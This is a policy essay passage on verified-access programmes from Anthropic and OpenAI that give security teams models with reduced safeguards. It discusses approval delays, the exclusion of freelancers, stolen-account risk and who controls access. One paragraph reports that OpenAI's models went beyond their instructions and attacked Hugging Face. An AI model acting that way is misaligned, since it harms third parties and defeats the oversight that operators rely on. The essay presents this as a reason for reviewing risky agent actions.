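Delay is the more serious problem during an attack. The intruder's recorded actions at Hugging Face spanned about four and a half days, so a team that applied for Defense Access on the first morning and waited two days would have spent nearly half the attack without it. An outside response firm with no approval would wait those two days and then about another week before it could help a client. At OpenAI, an individual who loses every means of signing in must wait 48 hours even with a valid recovery key.

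WWT advises defenders to apply before an incident, and Defense Access's requirements are light enough for most security teams to meet. But small organisations often start thinking about incident response during their first incident. A developer could offer them temporary access within an hour and have a person watch the session. Attackers would fake emergencies to get this access, so it would work only for tasks such as log analysis, where a wrong approval does little harm.

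### Researchers without an organisation

Both companies exclude individuals from the tiers meant for offensive work. In August, OpenAI said both Daybreak tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. This rule puts skilled freelancers at a disadvantage to beginners at large testing firms, even though independent researchers find many serious flaws.

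The companies can reply that an organisation is easier to check and has more to lose. It can vet its staff, control their computers and discipline anyone who misuses the model, whereas a freelancer works unsupervised. That supports asking freelancers for more evidence, but not necessarily refusing them all. Ten years of credited discoveries are better proof of a researcher's good character than a background check. Under Anthropic's rules, such a researcher might qualify by forming a company and earning a CVE credit in its name, if the company also met the security requirements. This route is hard to defend because it depends on paperwork rather than skill.

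### Stolen and shared accounts

Verification concentrates the risk in fewer accounts, each more valuable to a thief. If every account had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), an organisation with 75 users would have about a 53% chance of losing at least one, and one with 25 users about 22%. This increase in risk with the number of users is a good reason for Anthropic's seat limits.

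The security requirements address the same problem. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop allowing long-lived API keys, which a thief can use until somebody notices. A key that expires within seven days gives a thief at most a week of access. OpenAI's physical security keys hold a credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. These measures don't stop an approved employee from misusing their access or using it as a favour to a friend, so developers still need to monitor verified accounts, and verified users can expect some false alarms.

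Verifying the user also does not stop an agent from going beyond its instructions. After its own models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It therefore encourages Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

### Who decides who is a defender

Two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now decide which security professionals can use some of the strongest tools in their field. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which probably favours well-known firms. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak isn't available in every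 region.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and accepted responsibility for the error, but the users had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

The US government takes part in Specialized Access reviews, so a European grid operator that wants to test its own control systems with Claude would have to submit to a review involving a foreign government. Some operators will refuse, and their systems may go without this testing.

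Somebody has to decide who gets a developer's most dangerous product, and the developer has a fair claim to make that choice. Anthropic also relies partly on outside judgement by accepting credentials from bodies such as CREST, which makes its decisions more predictable than if it assessed everyone from scratch. Its handling of refusals is weaker. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also judges the new application. An independent reviewer could examine disputed cases confidentially, so that attackers don't learn how the checks work.
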